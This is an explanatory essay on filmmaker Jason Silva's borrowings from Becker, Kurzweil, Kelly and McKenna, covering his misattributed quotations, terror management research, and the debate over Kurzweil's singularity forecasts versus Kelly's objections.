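# Jason Silva's intellectual influences: Becker, Kurzweil, Kelly, McKenna and Watts

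## Who Jason Silva is and how he uses other thinkers

Jason Silva (born in Caracas in 1982) is a Venezuelan-American filmmaker, television host and public speaker. He makes short, fast videos about technology, consciousness and death, and he presents technology, lately including AI, as a way for people to outgrow their limits. He usually builds this case from quotations, and five thinkers matter most to it: Ernest Becker, the anthropologist who wrote *The Denial of Death*; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts the growth of machine intelligence; Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology and a founding editor of *Wired*; Terence McKenna, a lecturer on psychedelic drugs; and Alan Watts, who explained Zen and other Asian traditions to Western audiences.

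### Career

Silva studied film and philosophy at the University of Miami. There he and Max Lugavere made *Textures of Selfhood*, an experimental film about hedonism and spirituality, which caught the attention of Current TV, the cable network that Al Gore co-founded. Silva presented and produced programmes for Current from 2005 to 2011. He had formed his view of technology before he left. When Brain Pickings asked both presenters about the future of science in *Brain-picking CurrentTV's Max Lugavere & Jason Silva* (2010), Lugavere talked about good design and free information, while Silva said that science and technology are "really the only things that have helped humans overcome problems".

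He also made a short film, *The Immortalists*, and began a longer documentary, *Turning Into Gods*, which remains unfinished. The videos that made him well known online followed in 2011 and 2012. One of them, *Radical Openness*, premiered at the TEDGlobal conference in June 2012. That September he gave a talk called "We Are the Gods Now" at the Sydney Opera House.

Silva reached a much larger audience through television as a host of *Brain Games*, a National Geographic series about perception and decision-making. He joined in 2013 and stayed for five seasons. In May 2013 he also started *Shots of Awe*, a YouTube series of very short documentaries. He claims more than 100 million views for it, and hundreds of keynotes for companies and conferences, on *Humanizing the future*, the website where he now sells his talks. By 2026 he was offering talks on AI and awe, along with two books, *The Ecstatic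 States of America* and *Sacred Derangement*.

Silva had published little sustained argument before those books, so readers have to piece together his beliefs from interviews, captions and videos, most of them improvised.

### Singularity, transhumanism and techno-optimism

Silva often talks about the singularity. The term refers to a predicted time when technological change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes so fast and deep that life afterward is hard to foresee. Silva uses it more loosely. He told Costello (2012), in *Concrete Playground meets techno-philosopher Jason Silva*, that biotechnology and genetic engineering would let people expand their brains the way they add memory to a computer, and he called that the singularity. He was describing the improvement of human beings, which could happen without machines surpassing them.

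That improvement belongs more properly to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. This is a view about what people should pursue, so someone can hold it and still think the singularity is a fantasy. Silva holds it with few reservations. He told Costello that death is "a brute biological horror" and has become obsolete now that ideas evolve faster than genes.

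Techno-optimism is the belief that technology improves human life on balance and will keep doing so. The New Statesman profile of Silva calls his version "evangelical". When Costello raised the writer Nicholas Carr's complaint that the internet damages people's ability to read deeply, Silva admitted to feeling overloaded himself, but called the trouble growing pains and predicted that upgraded brains would cure it. If the remedy for any harm from technology is more technology, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the belief. Silva conceded more on two other points, allowing that immortal people might procrastinate for ever and agreeing that graduates were already finding their skills out of date.

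### The performing philosopher

Silva calls himself a performance philosopher. In an essay for the website Big Think, he traces the idea to Timothy Leary, the psychologist who promoted LSD in the 1960s, and the designer Buckminster Fuller. Leary used to say that Aristotle would have a talk show if he were alive. Silva says Aristotle would now film himself on a phone and post the video on YouTube.

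The emphasis on packaging is deliberate. In April 2012 Ross Andersen profiled Silva for *The Atlantic* under the headline "A Timothy Leary for the Viral Video Age". In a passage reprinted on the blog Afflictor, the profile describes how the media theorist Marshall McLuhan visited Leary in prison and advised him that his ideas would spread only if he refined their packaging. Leary learned to smile and came out ready for television. Silva answered the common complaint that he narrates his videos like a voice-over by telling Andersen that feeling an experience is not enough and that someone has to narrate it as it happens.

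Silva records himself speaking without a script, and he and his collaborators combine the recording with quickly cut images and music. The Atlantic's *Make Time for Awe* describes three-minute clips in which he "hardly takes a breath" over digitally animated film. The Dish's *Radical Openness* (2012) reprints a remark in which he calls the videos "souvenirs" of an ecstatic state. He also compared them with cathedrals and songs, which preserve a passing vision too. On his website he says that he designs the films "to induce a state" as well as to convey an idea. A film can therefore elate viewers as he intends even if its idea is false.

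Most of Silva's words are quoted from other people. In his short Big Think essay, he quotes more than a dozen, including Walter Benjamin, Werner Herzog, Norman Mailer and McKenna. He explained the habit most fully to Mark Divine in a 2018 episode of the Unbeatable Mind podcast, *Jason Silva and his addiction to cognitive ecstasy*. Silva said that a religious person might have a line from the Bible for every interesting experience, and that he does the same with the intellectuals he has come across, who are his "source code".

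In the conversation with Divine, for example, Silva treats a drug experience, two scenes from fiction and a remark about the search for meaning as descriptions of the same thing. He begins with Gordon Wasson, an amateur student of fungi who took psilocybin mushrooms in Mexico and wrote of spending the night "uttering ejaculations of amazement". That reminds him of the heroine of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, who travels through a wormhole, sees a celestial event and says that they should have sent a poet. He then turns to F. Scott Fitzgerald's Dutch sailors catching sight of the New World, and finally to the novelist Walker Percy on the despair of not being "on to something".

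These writers are linked by the similar feelings they describe. Silva says he is "obsessed with finding parallel accounts of my experiences", and he wants other thinkers to vet his astonishment. He finds agreement because that is what he searches for. Wasson and Fitzgerald can show him that other people have felt awe, but not that the awe was a response to something true about the universe. He does not look for a writer who felt the same thing and drew the opposite conclusion.

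The same loose use of sources can lead Silva to claim more than they do. He tells Divine that people design tools and that the tools then change how people act and think, which few would dispute. A few sentences later he moves from this claim about causes to one about what a person is, saying that "our creations are part of our skin". The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook or a phone can be part of someone's mind. Silva cites them, but he adopts their conclusion without their argument.

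Silva does not always ask to be judged as a theorist. When he sent out a video on McKenna's idea that psychedelic mushrooms helped early humans develop language, he described it as "an imaginative interpretation" and said that it was not an empirical scientific presentation. Dangerous Minds' *Musings on Terence McKenna's Emergence of Language* prints his note. Colavito criticizes him in *What Jason Silva's Daily Grail Interview Tells Us About Drugs, the Sublime*, calling him "a hyperverbal person talking faster than he thinks" and placing him in a century-long attempt to find a replacement for religion.

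### Whom he names, and when

The cast changes with the date and, even more, with the audience.

| Date | Occasion | Of the five | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 or later | Big Think essay by Silva | McKenna | Leary, Fuller, Sagan, Herzog |
| September 2012 | Interview with Costello | Becker, Kurzweil | Freeman Dyson, Alan Harrington |
| January 2018 | Unbeatable Mind podcast | Becker, Kelly, McKenna | McLuhan, Sagan, Clark, Percy |
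| 2026 | Jason Silva's website | Kurzweil, Kelly | McLuhan, Stewart Brand |

Silva cites Becker whenever he talks about himself. He told Divine that he had been an anxious child who feared his parents would die, and that *The Denial of Death* explained the anxiety to him. He brings up McKenna when discussing style or altered states. In another interview from the same year, *Jason Silva* (Dare, 2018), he named Leary and McKenna as the "standup philosophers" behind his way of speaking.

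On his 2026 website, Silva doesn't list Becker or McKenna among the thinkers he draws on. This is weak evidence that he has dropped them, because the site exists to sell talks to companies, and a software firm booking a speaker has more use for Kelly and Kurzweil than for Becker's ideas about death or McKenna's advocacy of psychedelic mushrooms. Silva doesn't mention Watts on any of the four occasions, so Watts's influence is the hardest of the five to establish from what Silva says about himself.

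Silva also draws on thinkers outside the five. He took the idea of philosophy as performance from Leary and the idea that tools remake their makers from McLuhan. He got the phrase "we are as gods", which the title of the Sydney talk echoes, from Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Erik Davis gave him a history of the mystical side of technology, *TechGnosis*, which Silva endorsed.

### How reliable the quotations are

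If intellectuals are Silva's scripture, it matters whether he cites them correctly. Not every error in print is his. In Costello's interview, Alan Harrington, who wrote *The Immortalist*, appears as "Aaron" Harrington, but a transcriber or interviewer could easily have misheard. Silva can also remember wording well, and he recited the Fitzgerald passage to Divine nearly as it appears in *The Great Gatsby*. He is weaker at identifying who originally said something.

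On Divine's podcast, Silva credited Kelly with the line "We are the sex organs of technology." Kelly did write almost exactly those words in *Humans Are the Sex Organs of Technology* (2008), and he used them again in an interview reported in Make's *Kevin Kelly on Technology* (2008). But the image is much older. William Kuhns, who compiled a dictionary of McLuhan's quotations, finds it in McLuhan's *Understanding Media* (1964), where man becomes "the sex organs of the machine world, as the bee of the plant world". Kuhns also lists a second passage from the book that is even closer to Kelly's wording, with "the technological world" in place of "the machine world".

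Kelly does not mention McLuhan in his post, but Next Nature, a website that reprinted it, pointed readers to McLuhan's *Playboy* interview, where McLuhan uses the image again. In McLuhan's version, people's devotion to machines brings them wealth. Kelly added the claim that technology has its own agenda and will one day reproduce without human help. Silva used the line more mildly, to agree with Divine that people's designs shape them in return. In his next answer, he praised McLuhan for a different saying and gave no sign of knowing that the first was also McLuhan's.

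Silva, again talking to Divine, credited McKenna with the saying "You become what you behold." McKenna very probably did say it, since the podcast Psychedelic Salon issued an April 1995 lecture of his under the title *We Become What We Behold*. But Kuhns traces the saying to William Blake. McLuhan was using it by 1960, and he credits Blake in the passage that Kuhns quotes from that year. Blake's wording in his long poem *Jerusalem* is "they became what they beheld", which is closer to a curse than to advice. Silva turns it into a technique, reasoning that if surroundings form the self, a person can "stage design" those surroundings. Later in the same conversation he named Blake and paraphrased his lines about a world in a grain of sand, but didn't connect him with the saying.

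In 2012 Silva told Costello that the line "There are decades when nothing happens and there are weeks when decades happen" came from Kurzweil's book on exponential growth. People usually credit it to Lenin, on little evidence. O'Toole (2020), in *There are decades when nothing happens*, reports that the British politician George Galloway attributed it to Lenin. He also gives two similar remarks, one by Karl Marx about days "into which 20 years are compressed" and one by the Mexican poet Homero Aridjis about centuries in which nothing happens. He does not name Kurzweil. Lenin expressed a similar idea in 1918, when he wrote that the revolution had destroyed one of the oldest monarchies "in the space of a few days". Snopes examined the attribution to Lenin in July 2024, and CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks, lists its verdict as "not verifiable".

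This slip is more serious than the other two because the sentence contradicts the theory Silva used it to support. It describes history as long periods of stillness broken by upheaval. Kurzweil claims that technology grows exponentially, by a similar proportion in each period, which would leave no decades in which nothing happens.

In October 2010, Silva discussed the singularity and immortality on a podcast. The host, Danaylov (2010), wrote in *Jason Silva* that the part of the conversation he would keep was a long quotation about "spurious realities", which Silva had attributed to the Imaginary Foundation. The quotation's opening sentences closely follow "How to Build a Universe That Doesn't Fall Apart Two Days Later", a 1978 speech by the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick.

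The best-known description of Silva also has an uncertain origin. His website and Guess's *8 Questions with Jason Silva* both credit *The Atlantic* with calling him "part Timothy Leary, part Ray Kurzweil, and part Neo from The Matrix". World Science Festival's biography, *Jason Silva*, gives the line without a source. It may instead have come from the technology site Singularity Hub in December 2011, four months before Andersen's profile. The caption to Dailymotion's video *Radical Openness* (2015) is weak evidence for this, because it gives the three-part description without a credit and separately credits *The Atlantic* with "Timothy Leary of the Viral Video Age". Andersen's headline, which did appear in *The Atlantic*, compares Silva only with Leary, not with Kurzweil.

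## Ernest Becker: the fear of death as the starting problem

Ernest Becker (1924–1974) was an American cultural anthropologist who taught at Syracuse, Berkeley and finally Simon Fraser University in Canada. He published *The Denial of Death* in 1973, while dying of cancer, and it won the Pulitzer Prize after his death. Becker wanted to combine existing ideas more than to propose new ones. He took much of his psychology from Otto Rank, an early colleague of Freud who later broke with him, and his account of dread from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard.

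In a 2012 question-and-answer session, Silva said that he found Becker's book first and that it led him to Kurzweil. He therefore came to technology looking for an answer to a problem he had already read about in Becker.

### The argument of *The Denial of Death*

In *The Denial of Death*, Becker bases his argument on what he calls the existential paradox. A human being has a name, a life history and a mind that can think about atoms and infinity, which makes each person "a small god in nature". But the same person lives in a body that aches, bleeds and will one day be "food for worms". Other animals die too, but Becker thinks they have no idea of themselves. He describes herds that keep grazing while hunters shoot the animals beside them.

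Becker believes nobody could bear to keep this paradox fully in mind. He relies on the psychoanalyst Gregory Zilboorg, who reasoned that an animal needs a constant fear of death to protect itself, but that a person who constantly felt this fear could not function. People must therefore repress it, which takes continual effort even when they feel calm.

Some psychologists of Becker's time argued instead that children learn to fear death from cold or hostile parents, and that a well-loved child grows up largely free of this fear. Becker replies that good care only hides the fear better. He admits that this argument is awkward, because someone who explains missing evidence by repression can never be proved wrong, and he accepts that the dispute may never be settled. His evidence is thin. He mentions tests of skin response, children who became anxious after earth tremors in California, and airline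 passengers who injured themselves jumping from a plane when an engine backfired. The last two cases show that danger frightens people, but not that a hidden fear of death was already influencing them.

People cannot escape death, but they can have self-esteem, the feeling that their lives count in the scheme of things. Becker calls this feeling cosmic heroism and thinks everyone needs it. Children show the need openly when they quarrel over who got more juice, while adults disguise it as an interest in a bigger car or a slightly better house.

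Every society supplies what Becker calls a hero system, a set of roles and customs through which its members can earn the feeling that they are contributing to something that will last. The role can be as grand as Churchill's or as humble as a coal miner's. People build a cathedral or a skyscraper, or raise a family, hoping it will outlive them. People usually call such an undertaking an immortality project. The philosopher Sam Keen uses that phrase in his foreword to *The Denial of Death*, while Becker more often writes of a "causa-sui project", an attempt to be the cause of oneself.

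For Becker, a society can be religious without believing in God. He counts Soviet communism, consumerism and faith in science as religions because each gives people a way to feel significant. Keen warns that when two groups base their sense of significance on incompatible beliefs, each group's existence threatens the other, and they may fight as if their lives were at stake.

### Religion, romance and art

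Becker examines three ways of satisfying the need for cosmic heroism. Christianity, the most complete of them, gave everyone a part in God's plan, however poor or weak they were, and treated their helplessness as a condition of salvation. People still needed cosmic heroism after religious belief declined.

Many people turned to romantic love and asked a partner to give their lives the meaning that God had given. Becker thinks this is too much to ask of anyone. A partner has their own wishes and grows old. Someone who measures their worth by a partner will see each of the partner's failings as a threat to themselves.

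The third answer is creative work. Artists cannot accept the meanings others share, so they make their own and put them into a work. Becker admires this solution but thinks it fails too, because the work is perishable and the artist has no authority to declare it important. Freud is his main example. Psychoanalysis was Freud's bid for immortality, but as an agnostic he could offer it only to people whose existence was no more secure than his own. Becker follows Rank and Kierkegaard in concluding that even a creative person should finally surrender the work to a power beyond humanity.

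Becker calls all these answers illusions. By an illusion he means a world of meaning that people have made, not simply a mistake, and he thinks people cannot live without one. He judges illusions by how much freedom, dignity and hope they provide. Religion at its best does well on all three, although he denies that he is defending religion as people practise it.

As part of the same discussion, Becker contrasts the artist with the neurotic in chapter 9. Most people stay sane by attending to small tasks and ignoring the rest. Artists and neurotics both take in more of the world than they can manage. Artists turn the excess into a work outside themselves, while neurotics turn it on themselves and the people close to them. Becker says the difference is largely one of talent, and that great artists can have crippling symptoms and make those around them miserable.

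### Testing the fear of death

Becker did no experiments, but three American psychologists, Sheldon Solomon, Jeff Greenberg and Tom Pyszczynski, turned his ideas into terror management theory, a research programme on how the fear of death affects belief and behaviour. In World Science Festival's *What's Behind Everything You Do?*, Solomon tells the physicist Brian Greene that he found Becker's books by accident in 1980, while looking for one by Freud. The three friends took eight years to publish their first paper on Becker. One reviewer wrote that its ideas could interest no psychologist "alive or dead", and a journal editor eventually advised them to collect data.

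Psychologists began by testing Becker's claim that self-esteem protects people from anxiety. They gave volunteers invented personality reports, some written to raise self-esteem and others to leave it unchanged. They then told some volunteers to expect painful electric shocks and others that they would only watch coloured lights. To gauge arousal, they measured how well each person's skin conducted electricity. The prospect of shocks made people with unchanged self-esteem clearly more anxious, while those whose self-esteem had risen reacted only slightly. This supports Becker's view of self-esteem, but the volunteers were afraid of pain, so the experiment provides little evidence about the fear of death.

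Psychologists call the programme's main method mortality salience. Researchers ask one group to think about their own death and another to think about something else, then compare how strongly the two groups defend their beliefs. In an early study, 22 judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges in the comparison group set an average of $50. According to World Science Festival's interview, those reminded of death set a figure nine times higher. Solomon explains that moral offences threaten the beliefs that keep the fear of death away, so the judges reminded of death punished the offence more severely. The judges rejected this explanation. Their denial fits Becker's theory of repression, but they would also have denied the influence if it did not exist.

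Hundreds of similar experiments followed. In 2010 Brian Burke and two colleagues combined 277 of them, from 164 articles, and found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted responses, which is a fairly large effect for social psychology. Such an average can be too high if researchers publish their successful experiments but not their failed ones.

Many Labs 4, a replication project, repeated a 1994 experiment in which American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then judged two writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticized it. In the original experiment, thinking about death made students favour the patriotic writer more strongly. The replication tested about 2,200 people at 21 laboratories and found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure.

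Pyszczynski and two colleagues replied in 2020 that some of the laboratories had tested fewer people than the project's plan required. When they removed those laboratories, the effect appeared in the remaining ones that used the founders' procedure. The objection is reasonable, but the result rests on a smaller part of the data, and Pyszczynski, who helped choose that part, also helped found the theory. The Burke average therefore looks too optimistic as a guide to what a new experiment would find. People do fear death, but the experiments have not established Becker's larger claim that this fear lies behind most of what they do.

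### What Silva takes from Becker

Silva accepts the larger claim and uses it to tell his own life story. On Unbeatable Mind, he repeated Becker's contrast between the neurotic and the artist, including Becker's phrase about the neurotic who "chokes on his introversions". He placed himself on both sides, saying that he had been a neurotic child whose parents' divorce took away his sense of safety early, and that making videos gave his anxiety an outlet. He described himself as obsessed with "immortalizing inspiration" and added that as a boy he had been terrified that God might not exist.

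Those videos are an immortality project by Becker's definition, and Silva comes close to saying so, but he leaves out Becker's warning that the creative solution also fails. He also explains modern anxiety more simply, saying that people have "no outlets for their angst". Becker thought that they had lost a shared belief that could make sense of their lives. An outlet such as making videos can relieve anxiety without restoring that belief, and Silva's continued search for such a belief suggests that the videos were not enough for him.

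Silva also took up the paradox that humans are "simultaneously gods and worms", which he placed at the crux of the human condition in his interview with Dare, published in 2018 but probably conducted around 2014. He found the worm half "way too depressing" and looked for an alternative, first in religion and then in technology. His short film *The Immortalists*, which Danaylov posted in May 2010, had already followed that route. Danaylov describes Silva giving up on the answers of religion and philosophy and turning to scientists and futurists who expect technology to solve the problem of death. Matador Network summarized his position at the time as the belief that death is an evolutionary flaw.

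Becker thinks that no one can have self-awareness without a dying body, and that self-awareness makes such a body unbearable. Silva treats the dying body as a fault that engineers could repair. He told Dare that once people control ageing, self-awareness will no longer be housed in "a rotting vessel". In 2014 he called involuntary death an abomination.

In the 2012 session, a reader asked Silva whether the singularity was a fourth illusion that people use against death, after religion, romance and art. Silva granted that building technology could well be a way of dealing with mortality. This admission weakens his position less than it seems to, because Becker thought that everyone needs an illusion and that the choice is between better and worse ones.

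The singularity offers what Becker says a hero system must, because its believers live at a turning point in the history of the universe and can help bring about what comes next. But Becker also required that a good illusion not mislead people about death. This test is harder for Silva than for a painter who hopes to live on through a painting, because Silva's hope depends on a prediction about medicine. If the predicted treatments do not arrive in his lifetime, his belief will have misled him about his own death.

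Other writers have applied Becker's ideas to the same hopes. Ever Not Quite's *And Death Shall Have No Dominion* treats Don't Die, the movement led by the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, as a new form of death-denial that grows out of ordinary modern assumptions. This may well describe the motives of Johnson's followers, but only biological evidence can show whether any of his methods lengthen life.

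### Harrington and the longer life

Silva also recommends *The Immortalist* (1969), in which the American writer Alan Harrington argued that people should stop accepting death and use science to try to abolish it. The book is a strange companion to *The Denial of Death*. In chapter 11, under the heading "The Impossible Heroism", Becker praises Harrington's writing on the fear of death but calls his thesis "entirely fanciful and self-defeating".

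Harrington expected that people who lived for a very long time would gradually lose their fear of death, and with it much of their destructiveness. Becker replies, citing Jacques Choron, a writer on attitudes to death, that postponing death does not remove the fear of dying too soon. A virus or a stupid accident would deprive someone of 900 years instead of 90. Becker concludes that such a death would be ten times more absurd and so ten times more threatening, and that long-lived people would become more timid. He compares them with societies that blamed early deaths on evil spirits or broken taboos and restricted their lives with precautions. Becker notes that Harrington partly recognized this when he imagined people of the future kneeling to Luck before a giant slot machine.

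The first part of this argument is sound. Suppose that medicine ended ageing and left everyone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying each year from other causes. People would live another thousand years on average, so a thirty-year-old killed by a car would lose about a thousand years of life, compared with about fifty today.

It doesn't follow that people would be more afraid. A twenty-year-old has several times as many years to lose as an eighty-year-old, but young adults are not known for being cautious. Becker's own theory also counts against this claim. If people repress the fear of death, they are not adding up the years they could lose, and it is unclear why a larger total should frighten them more.

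Becker is more convincing when he says that the fear of death would survive a cure for ageing. Silva objects to having no choice about death, but such a cure would give people a choice about only one cause of it. To survive fatal accidents, they would also need to be able to store or copy their minds, and Silva has doubts about that. He told Unbeatable Mind that people who talk of uploading minds to computers forget how much of consciousness depends on having a body, although he allowed that a digital body might be enough.

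Becker's second objection doesn't depend on accidents. He thinks people want their lives to serve something beyond themselves as well as to continue, and that Harrington's future of endless pleasure wouldn't satisfy this want. The criticism applies less to Silva, who speaks of cancer, hunger and poverty as problems that technology should solve. Working on those problems would give a long life a purpose.

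The best reply to Becker is that explaining why people fear death does not show that they should accept it. A cure for cancer would not end the fear of death either, but nobody thinks we should stop looking for one. In *A Philosopher's Case Against Death*, the philosopher Linden starts from the idea that it is good to be alive and bad to die, and asks why so many people resist it. He takes worries about overpopulation and pensions seriously, but objects to the more common attitude that death is acceptable after a full life.

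Becker disputes the promise that a longer life would bring peace of mind, but he doesn't argue that eighty years is the right length for a life. According to the Ernest Becker Foundation's *Becker's Synthesis*, he never believed that science could solve the human problem, and he hoped instead for new illusions that would let people feel heroic without doing harm. Silva can therefore accept nearly all of Becker's psychology and still want medicine to slow or stop ageing, as long as he stops expecting it to free people from the fear of death that led him to seek a cure.

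## Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly: technology as the way past human limits

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor who built early machines for reading print and recognizing speech, and has published books forecasting machine intelligence since 1990. Kevin Kelly (born 1952), the *Wired* editor, writes about technology as a continuation of evolution. Silva went to Kurzweil for an answer to the fear of death that Becker described, and he cites both Kurzweil and Kelly as allies. The two agree that technology is accelerating, but since 2006 Kelly has argued that the singularity will not happen as Kurzweil describes it. One of Kelly's main examples is the cure for ageing that Silva hopes for.

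### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes a feedback process in which people use the tools of one stage to make the tools of the next, as engineers use today's computers to design faster ones. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work further. Kurzweil thinks this feedback happens in every evolutionary process, and he treats technology as the successor to biological evolution.

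Kurzweil turns the idea into a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = kW, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, k rises and the growth rate itself increases. Kurzweil found this pattern in 49 twentieth-century machines. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

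The model's result depends mostly on the second assumption. If discoveries become harder as people use up the easy ones, so that knowledge grows only with the square root of computing power, the model gives growth proportional to the square of time, which is far slower than exponential. Kurzweil accepts that any single method slows down as it nears its limits, but he expects engineers to replace it with another, as they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. They have done this several times in computing, which is good evidence about computers but much weaker evidence about medicine.

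Silva explains exponential growth to Dare by comparing 30 ordinary steps, which take a walker to 30, with 30 exponential steps, which reach a billion. His arithmetic is right. If the first step is one metre and each later step is twice as long as the one before, the walker covers 1,073,741,823 metres, about 27 times the distance round the earth. Half of that distance comes from the last step, so anyone who uses the comparison to predict the future needs a reason to think the doubling will last until the end.

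Kurzweil's best-known figure depends on late doublings in the same way. He says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He appears to give each decade the rate it reaches at its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. In Kurzweil's version, the 2090s account for 10,240 of the 20,460 years. If the doubling stopped in 2050 and the rate then held steady, the century would bring 2,220 years of progress, about a ninth of his total. It is also unclear what a "year of progress" measures. Calculations per dollar are defined, but to measure progress as a whole, Kurzweil has to decide which events in history count as major changes.

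Kurzweil (2005) places this acceleration in a history of the universe, which *The Singularity Is Near* divides into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. The singularity begins in the fifth. The first four epochs cover the past, and the last two are predictions that Kurzweil presents as a continuation of the same series.

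### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level in 2029 (Orf, 2026, *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* article). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, quotes his standard for that year, an AI able to "do everything that any human being can do". It also quotes his claim that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, which he calls the singularity.

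Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He still held to them in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, but he now expected intelligence to increase a millionfold.

Kurzweil's 2001 forecasts have been most accurate where they depended on computing alone. He expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s, and language models did so only a few years late. He also expected glasses and contact lenses to offer fully immersive virtual reality by 2010, but they did not. He wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, but American life expectancy rose by less than two years in that decade.

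Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that Kurzweil now expects "longevity escape velocity" by 2032, meaning that science will add at least a year of healthy life for every year a person lives. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted much the same milestone within ten years. Gefen describes scientists as intrigued but far from convinced.

In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scored the forecasts of several futurists and found that those who applied a few big ideas to every subject generally did poorly, even when the ideas were correct. One of his examples is the supreme importance of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil's record fits this pattern. He was largely right about computing but went wrong when he expected other fields to advance as quickly.

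### Kelly's technium

Kelly set out his theory in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He invented the word "technium" for all technology, culture and institutions seen as one connected system. Making a hammer, for example, takes a mine, a forge, a timber trade and people who know how to do the work, and each of these depends on further tools. In a passage reproduced by organism.earth, Kelly says the technium's essential quality is "a self-reinforcing system of creation".

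In the title *What Technology Wants*, Kelly uses "wants" to mean tendencies rather than conscious desires. In the book notes published by Sivers, he compares them with the wants of a protozoan, which are "more like an urge or a tendency". A plant, for example, grows towards light without wishing to. Kelly thinks technology similarly tends towards more complexity, diversity, specialization and sentience, whatever individual inventors intend.

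Kelly's best evidence is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and many people made electric lamps before Edison. These cases suggest that once the necessary parts exist, someone will soon combine them. They don't show that technology as a whole has a direction, let alone that the direction is good.

Kelly's case that technology does good is modest. In a 2014 interview, *The Technium*, he calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects each year to be slightly better than the last. Haldar's *Technium* quotes his admission that every new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves. Kelly thinks the benefits outweigh the problems because an invention also gives people a choice they did not have before. In the transcript of Carnegie Council's *What Technology Wants* (2010), the host introduces him with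 a similar line from his book, that enlarging technology increases options "for all those who come after us".

A small surplus is enough because it compounds. If people create 1 per cent more than they destroy each year, they will have 2.7 times as much after a century and about 21,000 times as much after a thousand years. In any one year, people would hardly notice the gain among the accidents and wars. Showing that the surplus exists is difficult. Kelly counts a new option as a good in itself, but new options can also be harmful, such as the option to make a more lethal virus.

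### Kelly against the singularity

Kelly made his first objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), a post on his blog, also called The Technium. He points out that an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. On an ordinary chart, it seems to shoot upwards just before the chart ends, wherever that is. Someone who drew one in 1800 could have concluded that the singularity was about to arrive.

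In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that the growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a single event, but argued that the size of the numbers still matters. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but growth from 10 million to 80 million changed society, even though the two curves look identical. He also showed that Kelly had relied on an invalid chart, which extended a straight line along a logarithmic time axis.

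Kelly is right that the curve contains no special date, so Kurzweil has to find one by comparing the curve with something else, such as the computing power of a brain. Such a comparison can still mark a real threshold, because a machine that can do the work of AI researchers may change the pace of research. When Kelly reposted his argument in early 2026, a reader objected that smooth trends can produce sudden changes, and a reply apparently written by Kelly agreed that "we could have a phase transition any day now".

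His second objection concerns wishful thinking. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly retells how the MIT researcher Pattie Maes collected predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. The dates matched the years the forecasters would turn seventy. Maes did not keep her data, so Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity himself and found that half fell before the forecaster would turn 100. This is weak evidence, because for a forty-year-old that includes any date in the next sixty years.

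AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a better test. If people predicted that human-level AI would arrive just before their own deaths, older forecasters would expect it much sooner than younger ones. In the data AI Impacts used, the correlation between age and expected waiting time was −0.017, which is practically zero. Kurzweil, who will be 97 in 2045, has said he wants to live to see it, but that does not make his forecast wrong.

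Kelly's third objection is the most important for Silva. In *Thinkism* (2008), he argues against the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve any problem by thinking about it, and he expects "not much" to happen the day after such a machine appears. Nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading all the existing papers, because they do not contain the answer. Researchers need new experiments, and experiments on living things take months or years. A superior intelligence could choose better experiments and interpret them faster, but it could not make a cell age faster.

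### What the evidence supports

Thinking alone should achieve the most in mathematics, which needs no experiments on cells, and AI has advanced very quickly there. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems. The year before, Google DeepMind's systems had solved four, taking up to three days on some.

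There is also evidence for the feedback in Kurzweil's law. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini language models to write and improve programs. One of its improvements shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. A saving of that size does not establish a law, but AlphaEvolve is an early example of a machine that can help to build better ones. Kelly had doubted in 2006 whether people were clever enough to build such a machine. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 now looks reasonable for work done on a computer.

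Medicine moves more slowly. About ten years ago, American researchers designed a trial called TAME to find out whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age. They planned to follow some 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years, and then spent years looking for funding. A six-year trial of an anti-ageing drug that began today would finish at the end of 2032, the year by which Kurzweil expects ageing to be defeated. Blood tests that estimate a person's biological age might give earlier answers, but researchers would first have to show that people whose results improve live longer.

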